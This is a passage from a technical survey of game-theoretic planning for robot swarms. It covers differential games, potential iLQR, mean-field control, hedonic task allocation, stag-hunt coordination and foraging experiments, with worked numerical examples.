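The integral runs from the start to a final time T, and Sᵢ is a terminal cost that depends on where the robots end up. The running cost Lᵢ usually adds up the squared distance to the robot's goal, the squared control effort and a penalty for being near other robots. In the simulations in *Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021), the proximity penalty for two vehicles d metres apart is (d − 2.4)² if d is below 2.4 and zero otherwise.

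A Nash equilibrium in a differential game can be open-loop or feedback. In an open-loop equilibrium, each robot chooses a plan at the start that depends only on the starting state and the time. In a feedback equilibrium, each robot chooses a rule that sets its control based on the current state. With open-loop plans, a robot treats the others' movements as given, whereas with feedback rules, it can change what the others do later by changing the state they react to.

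Feedback equilibria come from the Hamilton–Jacobi equations. Let Vᵢ(x, t) be the cost that robot i still has to pay from state x at time t if all robots play the equilibrium. Then

−∂Vᵢ/∂t = min over uᵢ of [Lᵢ + Σⱼ (∂Vᵢ/∂xⱼ) · fⱼ],

and at the final time Vᵢ equals Sᵢ. The sum contains the other robots' motions, which depend on the controls that minimise their own equations. No robot's equation can therefore be solved without the others'. Most of these systems have no solution in formulas, and a numerical solution on a grid soon becomes too large. Three vehicles with four state variables each need a grid in twelve dimensions, and with 20 points per dimension that is 20¹², or about four quadrillion points.

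### Two robots making room in an aisle

A one-dimensional case can be solved by hand. Two robots face each other in a narrow aisle, 40 cm apart. They need 100 cm between them and have one second to back away. The shortfall s starts at 60 cm and shrinks at the rate u₁ + u₂, the sum of their speeds. Each robot minimises the square of its own speed, integrated over the second, plus the square of the shortfall that remains at the end.

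The total cost is lowest when both robots back away at 24 cm/s. They end 12 cm short, and each has a cost of 24² + 12² = 720.

In the open-loop equilibrium, each robot takes the other's plan as fixed, and its best speed equals the final shortfall. Both back away at 20 cm/s and end 20 cm short, so each has a loss of 20² + 20² = 800. They move too little because each counts its own loss from the shortfall and ignores the equal loss to the other.

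For the feedback equilibrium, we can try V = p(t) × s² in the Hamilton–Jacobi equations. This gives dp/dt = 3p² with p = 1 at the end, so

V = s² / (1 + 3(1 − t)),

and each robot's speed at any moment is s / (1 + 3(1 − t)).

| Behaviour | Speed of each robot (cm/s) | Final shortfall (cm) | Cost to each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| joint optimum | 24 | 12 | 720 |
| open-loop equilibrium | 20 | 20 | 800 |
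| feedback equilibrium | 15, rising to 23.8 | 23.8 | 900 |

The price of anarchy, here the equilibrium cost divided by the optimal cost, is 1.11 with open-loop plans and 1.25 with feedback rules. Robots that can watch each other do worse in this game because each one holds back now, expecting the other to make up for it by working harder later.

A designer can remove the open-loop loss by making each robot count the final shortfall twice, once for itself and once for the other. Both then choose 24 cm/s. With feedback rules, the same change only reduces the real cost to about 760 each, because a robot still ignores the extra effort its delay causes the other to make. If each robot instead minimises the pair's total cost, including the other's effort, the joint optimum is a feedback equilibrium too.

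### Safe arrival from an approximate equilibrium

In *A differential game approach to multi-agent collision avoidance*, Mylvaganam, Sassano and Astolfi (2017) model N robots that must each reach their own target without hitting an obstacle or another robot. Because the exact equations are hard to solve, they construct feedback strategies that only approximate a Nash equilibrium. *A Hybrid Controller for Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance via a Differential Game Formulation*, by Cappello, Garcin and colleagues, restates the game and extends it.

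The players are virtual points, one per robot, that can move in any direction in the plane, and the real wheeled robots follow their paths. A point's running cost is its squared control effort plus its squared distance to the target, multiplied by a weight that grows without limit as the point nears an obstacle or another point's safety radius. A path that leads to a collision would therefore have infinite cost. Because the weight is a multiplier, a point resting on its target has zero running cost however closely others must pass, so its cost gives it no incentive to make room.

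The approximation replaces each Hamilton–Jacobi equation with an inequality that is easier to satisfy. It does this by adding to the controller an internal variable, ξ, which has no physical meaning and which the designer can steer freely. The resulting strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which a robot that switches to another strategy that still draws the system to the targets fast enough can lower its cost by at most a small amount ε.

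The strategies bring every robot to its target without collisions or deadlock if the robots start far enough apart, their targets are far enough apart and no obstacle walls off a target. This holds only while the state stays inside some region around the targets, and nobody knows its extent in advance. Outside that region robots can collide, as two of ten agents did under the 2017 controller in a simulation by Cappello and colleagues.

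Their own controller monitors the inequalities and resets ξ whenever one is about to fail. With the same starting positions, all ten agents reached their targets safely. Cappello and colleagues prove that this works from any permitted start, provided enough time passes between resets for a measure of the remaining cost to recover. The robots can check this condition while they move, but the designer cannot verify it beforehand. The controller also avoided deadlock when two real Khepera IV robots had to swap places head-on, a symmetric situation that easily produces it.

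Neither result guarantees the system optimum. Each robot's cost includes only its own effort and distance to the target, so it ignores the detours it forces on others, as in the aisle example. The ε bounds only what one robot could gain if it alone switched strategies, not the team's loss.

### A foraging swarm as an equilibrium

Özgüler and Yıldız, in *Foraging Swarms as Nash Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, ask whether a swarm can form at all if every member minimises only its own cost. Their N agents move along a line towards food at the origin. Agent i pays

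f × xᵢ(T)² + ∫ [uᵢ² + Σⱼ (a(xᵢ − xⱼ)² − r|xᵢ − xⱼ|)] dt.

The first term penalises the robot for ending far from the food, and uᵢ is the robot's speed. The term with a attracts it to the other robots, and the term with r repels it from them. "Foraging" here means travelling to food together, without picking anything up or carrying it home.

This game provably has exactly one Nash equilibrium, provided that small changes in the starting positions cause only small changes in the strategies. The agents never change order, the group stays together and, given enough time, the gaps between neighbours become equal. In a simulation where three of ten agents left and two new ones joined, the spacing became regular again.

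For two agents, the gap d between them obeys d²d/dt² = 2a × d − r. In a long run, the gap settles at r/(2a), where attraction and repulsion balance, then shrinks near the end as both agents approach the same food. With a = f = 0.5 and r = 1, it settles at 1 and ends at about 0.67. The article's formula gives a final gap of 0.33, which is inconsistent with the article's equations of motion. The correct limit for the final gap is r/(α(α + f)) with α = √(Na), instead of the article's r/(2(α + f)).

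In this game's joint optimum, each attraction and repulsion counts twice because it affects both agents. Doubling both leaves their balance point unchanged, so the selfish swarm settles into the same shape as the optimal one, but more slowly. The centre of the group moves identically in both cases. With T = 1 and f = 0.5, it covers only a third of the distance to the food because effort is penalised more than arriving late.

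A drawback of the model for robots with solid bodies is that the settled gap between neighbours, r/(Na), shrinks as agents join. The whole line is always shorter than r/a. With a = 0.5 and r = 1, ten agents stand 0.2 apart and a hundred stand 0.02 apart. A designer would have to adjust a and r to the size of the swarm, information that a swarm robot does not have.

### When one optimisation gives an equilibrium

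In Özgüler and Yıldız's game, the distance between two agents adds the same cost to each. Kavuncu and colleagues prove that this symmetry turns a trajectory game into a potential game, provided that each robot's control moves only that robot. The potential is the sum of all robots' private costs and each pair's shared cost, counted once. When one robot changes its path, only its private cost and its pair costs change in this sum, so the potential changes by the same amount as that robot's total cost. The set of paths that minimises the potential is therefore an open-loop Nash equilibrium, so solving one ordinary optimal control problem, instead of N coupled ones, finds an equilibrium.

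Nearness penalties need to be symmetric only within each pair. A robot can have a larger penalty for approaching a heavy truck than for approaching a small cart, as long as each vehicle's penalty for approaching the robot matches the robot's penalty for approaching that vehicle. Mylvaganam and colleagues' costs lack this symmetry because each robot's nearness penalty depends on its own distance to the target.

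The planner, called potential iLQR after the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, works in a loop:

1. Guess a control for every robot and simulate the paths.
2. Replace the equations of motion by linear ones, and the potential by a quadratic one, close to those paths.
3. Solve this simpler problem exactly.
4. Simulate the new controls and repeat until the paths stop changing.

The method of Kavuncu and colleagues took an average of 14 milliseconds for three vehicles at an intersection, over 1,000 random starts. iLQGames, which solves the coupled problems, took 89. Kavuncu and colleagues also had two small quadcopters swap places. The quadcopters replanned as they flew and changed altitude to pass each other.

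The minimum of the potential is generally not the system optimum, because the team's total cost includes each pair cost twice, once for each robot, while the potential includes it once. In the aisle, the potential is u₁² + u₂² + s², with s taken at the end. When both robots back away at 24 cm/s instead of 20 cm/s, the potential rises from 1,200 to 1,296, but the team's total cost falls from 1,600 to 1,440. Selfish and joint optima coincide if the pair costs are zero along the best paths, for instance because the robots never come close, or if each robot's cost includes its pair costs twice.

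A single designer of a swarm has little obvious reason to minimise the potential. The planner in *Potential iLQR* computes all paths centrally. It could minimise the team's total with the same amount of computation, since only the weight on the pair terms would change. An equilibrium is useful when the robots belong to different owners, who might otherwise depart from the plan.

Later planners relax the conditions or speed up the computation. According to *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025), distributed potential iLQR splits a large game into smaller ones among neighbouring robots, and another variant allows asymmetric costs.

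*PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) solves games that are only mostly potential, such as races in which drivers share an interest in not crashing but each wants to lead. It splits the robots' influence on each other into a symmetric part, which a potential can describe, and a competitive part. The solver works with the symmetric part and corrects for the competitive part in repeated passes. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by roughly γ, a number that measures the strength of the competition. γ averaged 0.00000004 for six cars merging on a motorway and 0.0002 for eight cars racing, so a few passes suffice in both. Unlike methods that replace the game with its nearest potential game, *PDO-Split* converges to an equilibrium of the original game, though possibly only a local one. On a track with eight miniature cars, it found each plan in under 200 milliseconds.

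An equilibrium plan is safe only if the other agents follow theirs. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) therefore have each aircraft plan against an imaginary opponent that can shift the others' controls towards a collision, up to a fixed limit. If the limit is zero, the result is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. They prove that the game remains a potential game if all aircraft have the same linear equations of motion and the same limit, and the penalty for being close depends only on distance. In simulations with up to eight agents, the method changed paths in risky encounters but hardly at all elsewhere, and it took modestly more computing time.

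### Choosing among equilibria in traffic

When two robots meet at a crossroads, either one going first is an equilibrium, and a planner that improves a first guess step by step ends at whichever equilibrium is closer to that guess. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for the equilibrium that minimises a global cost that the designer chooses, such as a weighted sum of the robots' costs.

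The algorithm first turns each robot's possible motions into a network of one-second moves. An outer search extends joint paths in order of their global cost. For each candidate path, an inner search checks whether any robot could have done better by changing only its own path. If so, the algorithm drops the candidate and all its extensions. At the crossroads, giving one robot more weight makes it go first. In a three-lane merge, changing the weights and the penalty for nearness shifts the merging car's behaviour from an aggressive cut-in to waiting for the others to pass.

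This removes the loss from settling on a bad equilibrium, but even the best equilibrium can have a higher cost than the system optimum. The aisle with open-loop plans has only one equilibrium, with a cost of 800 per robot, compared with 720 at the system optimum.

The inner search also uses a weaker test than the usual definition of equilibrium. It compares a robot's path only with others that reach the same end state in the same number of steps. By that test, the two robots that back away at 24 cm/s are in equilibrium, because a steady speed is the lowest-cost way to reach any given end point. But either could cut its cost from 720 to 648 by backing away at 18 cm/s and stopping short. The designer of a cooperative swarm may not mind, but a robot with another owner would have a reason to deviate. Engle and colleagues name incentives to follow the chosen equilibrium as a remaining challenge.

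### Very many robots

Planning time grows with the number of robots, so a mean-field approximation becomes an attractive alternative when there are hundreds. It replaces the individual robots with their distribution, which is the share of the swarm at each place. Each robot hardly affects this distribution and responds to it instead of to particular neighbours.

In a mean-field game, each robot takes the crowd's movement as given and chooses the best policy for itself. The game is in equilibrium when these choices together produce the movement that the robots assumed. In mean-field control, a designer chooses one policy for all robots and accounts for how that policy changes the crowd's movement.

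The selfish equilibrium and the system optimum can differ substantially, even though a single robot's influence on any other vanishes as the swarm grows. Suppose a large swarm can return to the nest by a detour that always takes 60 seconds, or through a gate that takes 60 seconds multiplied by the share of the swarm using it. The gate is never slower than the detour, so selfish robots all take it and need 60 seconds each. Splitting the swarm equally between the two routes would minimise the average time at 45 seconds, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

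With 100 robots, one more robot at the gate delays each of the others using it by only 0.6 seconds. When 50 are using it, those delays add up to 30 seconds, about as much as the newcomer saves by leaving the detour. A selfish robot ignores this sum however large the swarm becomes. Penalising each robot for the delay it causes raises its total for using the gate to 120 seconds multiplied by the share of robots using it, and selfish robots then split evenly between the gate and the detour.

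Cui, Li and colleagues (2022) use the cooperative version in *Scalable Task-Driven Robotic Swarm Control via Collision Avoidance and Learning Mean-Field Control*, partly because it is hard to design selfish costs that produce a given joint behaviour. They treat the whole swarm as a single learner whose state is the distribution of robots and whose action is a policy for all of them. They divide the arena into 36 squares, record the share of robots in each, and train a neural network on 300 simulated robots with a standard reinforcement learning method.

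The best policy for infinitely many robots is provably nearly optimal for a large finite swarm, with an error that shrinks to zero as the swarm grows, provided that small changes in the distribution of robots cause only small changes in the reward. In one step of the proof, the average of a quantity between −1 and 1 over N robots differs from its predicted value by at most 2/√N in expectation, which is 0.2 for 100 robots and 0.02 for 10,000.

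Collisions do not fit the mean-field model, because whether two robots collide depends on their exact positions. Cui and colleagues therefore use the learned policy only for the general direction and add a separate collision-avoidance routine that pushes robots apart. Their guarantee for the combination assumes that this routine displaces a robot by no more than 4Nr, where N is the number of robots and r is the radius of each. For 20 Krembots with a radius of 3.25 cm, this limit is 2.6 metres, so the guarantee is of little use in a small, crowded arena. Mean-field control thus leaves collision avoidance, the problem foraging robots have at the nest, to another method.

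Large groups can also compute a selfish equilibrium together. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm in Aggregative Games for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), 200 simulated robots, each exchanging messages with six neighbours, reached one in about half a second. Robots in an aggregative game affect each other only through a total or an average, so the model does not describe collisions between two particular robots.

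### What the planners need from a robot

| Work | Robots | Time for one solution | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuncu and colleagues | 3, simulated | 14 ms on average | an open-loop equilibrium |
| Cappello and colleagues | 2, real | usually under 100 ms | collision-free paths |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8, miniature cars | under 200 ms | a local equilibrium |
| Engle and colleagues | 2, simulated | under 5 s | the equilibrium with the lowest global cost |
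| Engle and colleagues | 3, simulated | up to almost 9 minutes | the same |

To compute an equilibrium, a planner must know the other robots' objectives. In a foraging swarm with a single designer, the form of each robot's cost function is known, but a neighbour's current goal depends on whether it is carrying an item and where it found the last one. Qin and colleagues point out that potential-game planners assume perfect knowledge of the other robots' costs and equations of motion.

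The robots must also know where the others are. Özgüler and Yıldız assume that every agent knows the position of every other, and leave open whether an equilibrium exists if agents see only their neighbours in the line. Cappello and colleagues' two robots got their positions from a motion-capture camera system, and a laptop planned their paths. A Krembot cannot work out even its own position. This also rules out mean-field control, because its policy sets a robot's motion based on the robot's position.

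Computing power is the remaining obstacle. Potential iLQR stores a table for each time step, with one row per control and one column per state variable. For N wheeled robots with two controls and four state variables each, a five-second plan in 0.1-second steps needs 400N² numbers. At four bytes per number, ten robots need 160 KB, which is more than a Krembot's total memory.

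## Tasks that must be divided or done together

In the foraging and driving problems so far, each robot could finish its job alone and needed the others only to keep out of the way. This is not true of collective transport, a form of foraging in which some items take several robots to carry. Kaminka (2025) writes that his model must be extended to cover collective transport, because the robots then have to coordinate while they work as well as when they collide.

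The time-based reward is misleading when robots must do a task together. A robot that waits beside a heavy crate for a partner that never comes collides with nobody, so its clock counts the whole wait as working time. The collision model also leaves out how robots choose jobs, so nothing in it prevents twenty robots from gathering at a heap that two could clear.

### Assigning vehicles to targets

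In 2007, Arslan, Marden and Shamma studied a group of vehicles that divide a set of targets among themselves, with each vehicle treated as a self-interested decision maker. In the usual form of this problem, target j has a value Vⱼ, and vehicle i succeeds there with probability pᵢⱼ. A target counts only once however many vehicles succeed, so the team's expected payoff is

G = Σⱼ Vⱼ × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)],

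where the product runs over the vehicles that chose target j. As in foraging, the designer needs local payoffs that agree with G.

*Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems* (Shamma, 2009) illustrates this difficulty with an example of two sensors and two sectors. The good sensor detects an event with probability 0.9 and the weak one with probability 0.1. The high sector is worth 3 and the low sector 2. The payoff pairs below list the good sensor's payoff first.

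| Good sensor | Weak sensor | Total | Own expected detections | Equal shares | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 2.90 | 2.7, 0.2 | 2.7, 0.2 | 2.7, 0.2 |
| high | high | 2.73 | 2.7, 0.3 | 1.37, 1.37 | 2.43, 0.03 |
| low | high | 2.10 | 1.8, 0.3 | 1.8, 0.3 | 1.8, 0.3 |
| low | low | 1.82 | 1.8, 0.2 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.62, 0.02 |

If each sensor counts only its own detections, both choose the high sector and the team loses 0.17. Equal shares are worse, because no pair of choices is stable. The weak sensor follows the good one to collect half of its detections, the good one leaves, and the cycle repeats. With the difference reward, the only equilibrium is the best assignment, because the weak sensor adds 0.03 in the high sector and 0.2 in the low one.

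The Shapley value also works here, because it would give the weak sensor 0.165 for joining the good one, which is still less than 0.2. Marden and Roughgarden note in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* that the equilibria under this rule are often near-optimal.

Arslan and colleagues let the vehicles negotiate by exchanging provisional choices and revising them. One of the two negotiation rules they proposed, binary log-linear learning, weighs only one alternative at a time. Shamma credits the 2007 paper with proving that this shortcut does not change the long-run share of time spent at each assignment. In the sensor example with the difference reward, the pair would spend 85 per cent of the time at the best assignment at a temperature of 0.1, and 97 per cent at 0.05.

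The other rule uses regret, a running average of how much more a vehicle would have earned from each target than from the one it chose, with recent rounds counting more. Each vehicle either switches to a target with high regret or, with some probability, keeps its current one. This inertia prevents all the vehicles from switching to the same target at once. In simulations, vehicles using these rules consistently reached near-optimal assignments.

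Negotiating before they set out lets vehicles test choices by exchanging a few messages, without the jams at the nest that come with learning from collisions. But each vehicle has to know what the others have chosen and what reward each target would give. Shamma describes a version of log-linear learning for vehicles that can reach only some targets from where they are. It restricts each new choice to reachable targets and still favours the assignment with the highest potential as the noise shrinks.

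Paccagnan and Marden (2018) later calculated how bad the equilibria of such games can be. They derived exact worst-case ratios for payoffs designed to give the best guarantee, and applied them to the vehicle–target problem. Their guarantees often match or exceed those of the best-known approximation algorithms.

Dividing tasks is easier if one robot can take on many. In *Distributed Task Allocation for Self-Interested Agents with Partially Unknown Rewards* (2023), every task at equilibrium goes to an agent that earns the most from it, and agents that earn less do not take it. The only waste is that two agents may both take a task if they tie for earning the most from it.

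### Self-interested robots that form groups

Often there are more robots than tasks, and each task can use several robots. In *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017) let each robot join the group for one task or stay idle. A robot's payoff depends on the task and the size of the group, but not on who else is in it. Economists call such games hedonic because players care only about the group they belong to. A grouping is stable if no robot would rather move to another group or become idle while the others stay where they are.

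A stable grouping always exists if, for any given task, no robot prefers a larger group to a smaller one, which Jang and colleagues call social inhibition. This condition is realistic when robots share a reward and get in each other's way. The robots may still rank the tasks differently, for example by distance.

The proof adds the robots one at a time. Each newcomer joins the group it prefers, which may make that group too large for one of its members. If that member leaves, the group returns to its old size and the others have no reason to move. The member that left joins its own best alternative and may displace another robot there. A robot that has displaced another can accept one more arrival without moving again, so with n robots present the chain ends after at most n moves. Adding all the robots takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 moves, which is 78 for 12 robots and 51,360 for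 320.

This limit depends on each newcomer waiting until the others have settled. Robots that revise their choices in any order can cycle without settling. Suppose three robots, A, B and C, each earn 4 alone at their favourite task, 3 alone at their second choice, 2 sharing the second choice and 1 sharing the favourite. These payoffs satisfy social inhibition.

| Robot | Favourite | Second choice | Starts at |
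|---|---|---|---|
| A | task 3 | task 2 | task 2 |
| B | task 1 | task 3 | task 1 |
| C | task 2 | task 1 | task 1 |

If the robots keep moving in the order A, B, C, and each makes its best available move, they return to their starting assignment after six moves. If C instead moves straight after A's first move, all three robots have their favourite tasks and stop. The algorithm of Jang and colleagues eventually gets the robots out of the loop because it uses random numbers to decide whose change counts when several robots revise at once. However, the limit of n(n + 1)/2 moves does not hold for every order.

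Every robot must also be able to communicate with every other, directly or through other robots. Each one keeps a list of who has chosen which task and sends it to its neighbours. When two lists differ, the one that has been revised more often replaces the other, and a random number breaks ties. With 320 robots and 20 tasks, the list takes about 200 bytes, which would fit in a Krembot's memory. The foraging robots in Kaminka's experiments, by contrast, did not communicate at all.

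### Three robots and two tasks

A stable grouping can be far from the best one. Suppose three identical robots choose between a patch of 18 items, which one robot can clear alone, and a large heap from which each robot can collect 5 items. Robots at the same place share their items equally.

| Robots at the patch | Robots at the heap | Total items | Items per robot at the patch | Items per robot at the heap | Who would move |
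|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 6 | – | nobody |
| 2 | 1 | 23 | 9 | 5 | the robot at the heap, to get 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 28 | 18 | 5 | either robot at the heap, to get 9 |
| 0 | 3 | 15 | – | 5 | any robot, to get 18 |

The only stable grouping has all three robots at the patch. They collect 18 items, or 64 per cent of the best total of 28.

Jang and colleagues prove that a stable grouping achieves at least half the optimum if the robots have social inhibition and a group's total payoff never falls when another robot joins. Like Vetta's proof, theirs adds copies of the robots, with the copies arranged in the best grouping. The example satisfies both conditions, and a variant of it shows that this bound cannot be improved. If the patch holds 6 items per robot and each robot at the heap collects slightly less than 6, the stable grouping achieves about 60 per cent of the optimum with three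 robots and 50.3 per cent with a hundred.

The guarantee of one half no longer applies when an extra robot can lower a group's total, but Jang and colleagues also give a formula that requires only social inhibition. The grouping achieves at least J/(J + λ) of the optimum, where J is its total payoff and λ is a sum over all tasks. Each task contributes the largest value of p × (a robot's payoff in a group of p, minus its payoff if it were in the group that actually formed). In the example, a robot alone at the patch would get 18 instead of 6, so λ is 12 and the formula guarantees 18/30, or 60 per cent, of the optimum, while the grouping actually achieves 64 per cent.

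Jang and colleagues simulated 100 cases with 12 robots and 3 tasks, and compared the stable grouping in each case with the best one, which they found by checking every assignment. The robots shared each reward equally, and each robot's travel cost was subtracted from its share. Almost all the stable groupings were near-optimal. Checking every assignment is impossible for 320 robots, but in simulations up to that size the formula for the guaranteed minimum gave, on average, more than 60 to 70 per cent of the optimum.

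As in the earlier example with two patches, equal shares cause the loss. Under the difference reward, one robot would clear the patch and the other two would go to the heap, so the swarm would collect all 28 items. If the robots are identical and each task has diminishing returns, every stable grouping under this reward is optimal. Any move that raised the total would also raise the mover's own reward, so no single move can improve a stable grouping, and with diminishing returns such a grouping is the best one.

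### A crate that takes two

Social inhibition fails for a job that one robot cannot do alone, because a robot waiting at a heavy crate does better when another joins it. This situation is a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

Suppose two robots each choose between the crate and light items. The crate is worth 10 but needs both robots. A robot collecting light items brings in 3 in the same time.

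| First robot | Second robot | Total | Equal shares of what each job yields | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crate | crate | 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
| crate | light items | 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| light items | crate | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| light items | light items | 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Both robots going to the crate is an equilibrium, and so is both collecting light items. The second gives lower rewards but is safer, because a robot that collects light items gets 3 whatever the other does, while a robot that goes to the crate alone gets nothing. Under equal shares, the crate is the better choice only if the other robot goes there more than 60 per cent of the time. If both start by choosing at random, a robot gets an average of 2.5 from going to the crate and 3 from collecting light items, so learning leads both away from the crate.

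The difference reward lowers this threshold to 30 per cent, because it credits each robot with the whole crate, which would not have moved without that robot. Robots that start by choosing at random would then learn to lift the crate. The poor equilibrium remains, but with two robots a random start always favours the better equilibrium, as long as lifting the crate is worth more than collecting light items.

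The advantage shrinks with larger crews. Kaminka and Douchan mention AVERT, a system of four robots that each lift one wheel to move a vehicle. The next table gives the value of a crate as a multiple of what one robot collects alone, assuming that the crew is the whole group and that each robot at first goes to the crate half the time.

| Robots needed | Lifting is the best choice if the crate is worth more than | Difference reward leads random beginners to lift if it is worth more than | Equal shares do so if it is worth more than |
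|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

When four robots choose at random, a robot that goes to the crate is joined by the other three only one time in eight. Even with an aligned reward, the robots would therefore learn to ignore a crate worth 6, although lifting it would be worthwhile.

### Signals, commitments and shared stakes

A signal can remove the risk of waiting alone. Suppose the first robot to reach the crate switches on a lamp. A robot that sees the lamp can get 5 by joining and only 3 by collecting light items, so it joins. The first robot can therefore expect help at the crate. If the other robot sometimes misses the lamp and collects light items instead, going to the crate is still the better choice as long as the signal works more than 60 per cent of the time, or more than 30 per cent with the difference reward.

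Jang and colleagues solve the problem with an artificial reward for tasks that require a minimum number of robots. A robot whose crew is no larger than the minimum gets a dummy payoff, set higher than anything it could earn by joining a task that already has its minimum. In the crate example, a dummy payoff of 4 would send both robots to the crate regardless of what each expects the other to do. Because a robot's payoff never rises when others join its task, the robots again have social inhibition, so a stable grouping exists.

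The method guarantees full crews only if there are enough robots to fill every crew. With two crates and only two robots, one robot could wait at each crate forever without lifting it, because both would receive the dummy payoff and neither would gain by joining the other.

Smyrnakis and Veres describe a similar problem for a drone that is low on battery. It can land at once, which saves energy but makes the team's mission fail, or pick up a parcel first, which uses more energy and makes a later landing less safe. They propose weighting the drone's energy use much less than the team's result, or making the penalty for a failed mission larger than the highest possible penalty for energy use. Either choice makes the drone pick up the parcel, so the designer must be sure the parcel is worth the risk to the drone.

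### Transport by learning robots

In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025) trained four-legged robots with arms to squeeze an object between them, lift it and carry it. The robots cannot grip the object or exchange messages, so they coordinate only through the forces they exert. The reward encourages each robot to move as if it were rigidly attached to the object, with the right position and orientation. All robots use the same learned policy, which worked in simulation for teams of two to ten without retraining. Real robots also carried objects, but only light ones.

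Robots that carry an object together can also bear unequal shares of its weight. Suppose two robots hold the ends of a beam that is 2 metres long and weighs 10 kilograms, with its centre of gravity half a metre from the left end. The left robot carries 7.5 kilograms and the right one 2.5. If the right robot moves to the middle of the beam, each carries 5. The right robot would have no reason to move there if it minimised its own load.

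*Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) builds load sharing into the reward. Robots learn to navigate a cluttered space, move underneath an object and spread out to support it, even if its shape is irregular and its weight uneven. A central program trains the robots together, and each robot then acts on its own, an approach known as centralised training with decentralised execution. The load-sharing reward led to better coordination than strategies based only on the object's shape. The experiments do not include transport, which the paper leaves to future work.

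In *Cooperative Grasping for Collective Object Transport in Constrained Environments* (2025), a learned model chooses a pair of grasp points so that two robots can carry an object through a confined space. Because the model chooses both points together, neither robot has to predict where the other will grip.

These robots do not face the choice in the stag hunt, because their designers assigned the team to the object. The results show that robots can learn to lift and carry without a central controller during the task. They leave open whether robots would come to the crate if they learned separately and could collect light items instead.

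### Robots with different owners

The remedies described so far require one designer to write all the rewards. When robots belong to different companies, nobody can impose a difference reward on all of them. Kaminka and Douchan note that such robots need incentives to cooperate and may also have to coordinate without revealing private data. Van Calck and colleagues (2023) propose a market in which foraging robots buy and sell information.

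Jang and colleagues point out that the hedonic method works for swarms from different organisations as long as every robot has social inhibition. The robots announce which task they have chosen but not how much it is worth to them. But a stable grouping gives no organisation a reason to consider the others' losses.

Payments can supply that reason. In Shamma's routing example, 100 vehicles share 10 parallel roads, and each pays a toll equal to the delay it adds for the others. If cₖ is the travel time on a road with k vehicles, the toll is (k − 1) × (cₖ − cₖ₋₁). The toll has the same effect as the difference reward, but the owners pay it in real money, so they must agree on who collects it.

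In the doorway, pushing delays the other robot by 8 seconds, so the pusher's owner could be required to pay the other owner for 8 seconds of work. If the other robot backs off, backing off brings 16 and pushing brings 18 − 8 = 10. If the other robot pushes, backing off brings 8 + 8 = 16 and pushing brings 10 − 8 + 8 = 10. Backing off is better in both cases, and the money stays within the pair. However, the delayed robot's owner has an incentive to exaggerate the delay.

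Deposits could get two owners to cooperate in the stag hunt. Suppose each owner promises to send a robot to the crate and puts down a deposit worth 4. If only one robot appears, its owner receives the other's deposit. Otherwise, both owners get their deposits back. A robot that goes to the crate then earns 5 if its partner comes and 4 if it does not. A robot that collects light items instead earns 3 − 4 = −1 if its partner went to the crate and 3 if it did not. Going to the crate is better in both cases.

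The deposit works only if someone both owners trust can establish which robot came. Robots far from any central server would have to record this themselves, and some would have a reason to falsify the record. Kaminka and Douchan cite work on swarms that use proof-of-work for cooperation between owners. Proof-of-work requires a robot to solve a computational puzzle before it can add an entry to a shared record, so rewriting the record takes a lot of computation. Solving the puzzles uses computing power and battery charge, and small robots have little of either.

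## Running the method on robots: what the experiments found

Kaminka's group has tested its learning approach on robot dogs, with robots on a tabletop, in a warehouse simulator and in simulated arenas. In every experiment, the robots learned only how to react to an imminent collision, and the group measured what the whole swarm delivered. The rewards, learning rules and avoidance methods differed between studies, so the results are not a continuous test of a single system.

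### Robot dogs that kept changing their minds

Robots that switch between avoidance methods predate this line of work. Kaminka and Douchan describe a 2008 system by Avi Rosenfeld and colleagues that ranked the methods by how much time and fuel they used. A robot chose a method that used little when few robots were nearby and one that used more in a crowd. The researchers tuned the switching points offline, using the whole group's score. The robots could not have done this themselves during a run because none of them knew that score.

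In 2010, Kaminka and colleagues instead let each robot learn during the run. Each robot kept one estimate per method and used the effectiveness index (EI), the share of each cycle lost to avoidance, as its reward. The team tested this on robots in virtual worlds, on simulated robots and on foraging AIBOs, Sony's four-legged robot dogs.

The learning rates went as high as 0.8. At that rate, a robot's last two uses of a method determine 96 per cent of the method's estimated value, so one bad collision can change the robot's preference. The robots never settled on fixed choices. At any moment different robots were using different methods, and this shifting mixture often did better than a group that all used one method or chose at random. Kaminka and Douchan call this behaviour adaptation, and reserve "learning" for robots that converge on a fixed choice.

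### A warehouse that sells words

The group next studied order picking in Alphabet Soup, a simulator written by engineers at Kiva Systems. Robots carry buckets of letters to stations that assemble words, each of which stands for a customer's order. A central program assigns the buckets to the robots, but each robot avoids collisions on its own. The researchers kept the central program and replaced only the avoidance routine.

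Kaminka and Douchan compared seven ways of choosing a method, with groups of 10 to 40 robots and 60 repeats of each setting. Runs normally lasted ten minutes, and only the letters placed in the last 30 seconds counted.

| Rule | What a robot does at a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repel | moves back for 20 milliseconds | poor |
| Noise | moves in a random direction for 20 milliseconds | poor |
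| Aggression | picks at random between backing off and standing still until the other robot has moved | poor |
| Best evade | heads in the emptiest direction for a set time | among the top four |
| Original (the simulator's own rule) | picks at random between best evade and noise | among the top four |
| Random choice | picks one of the five methods above at random | among the top four |
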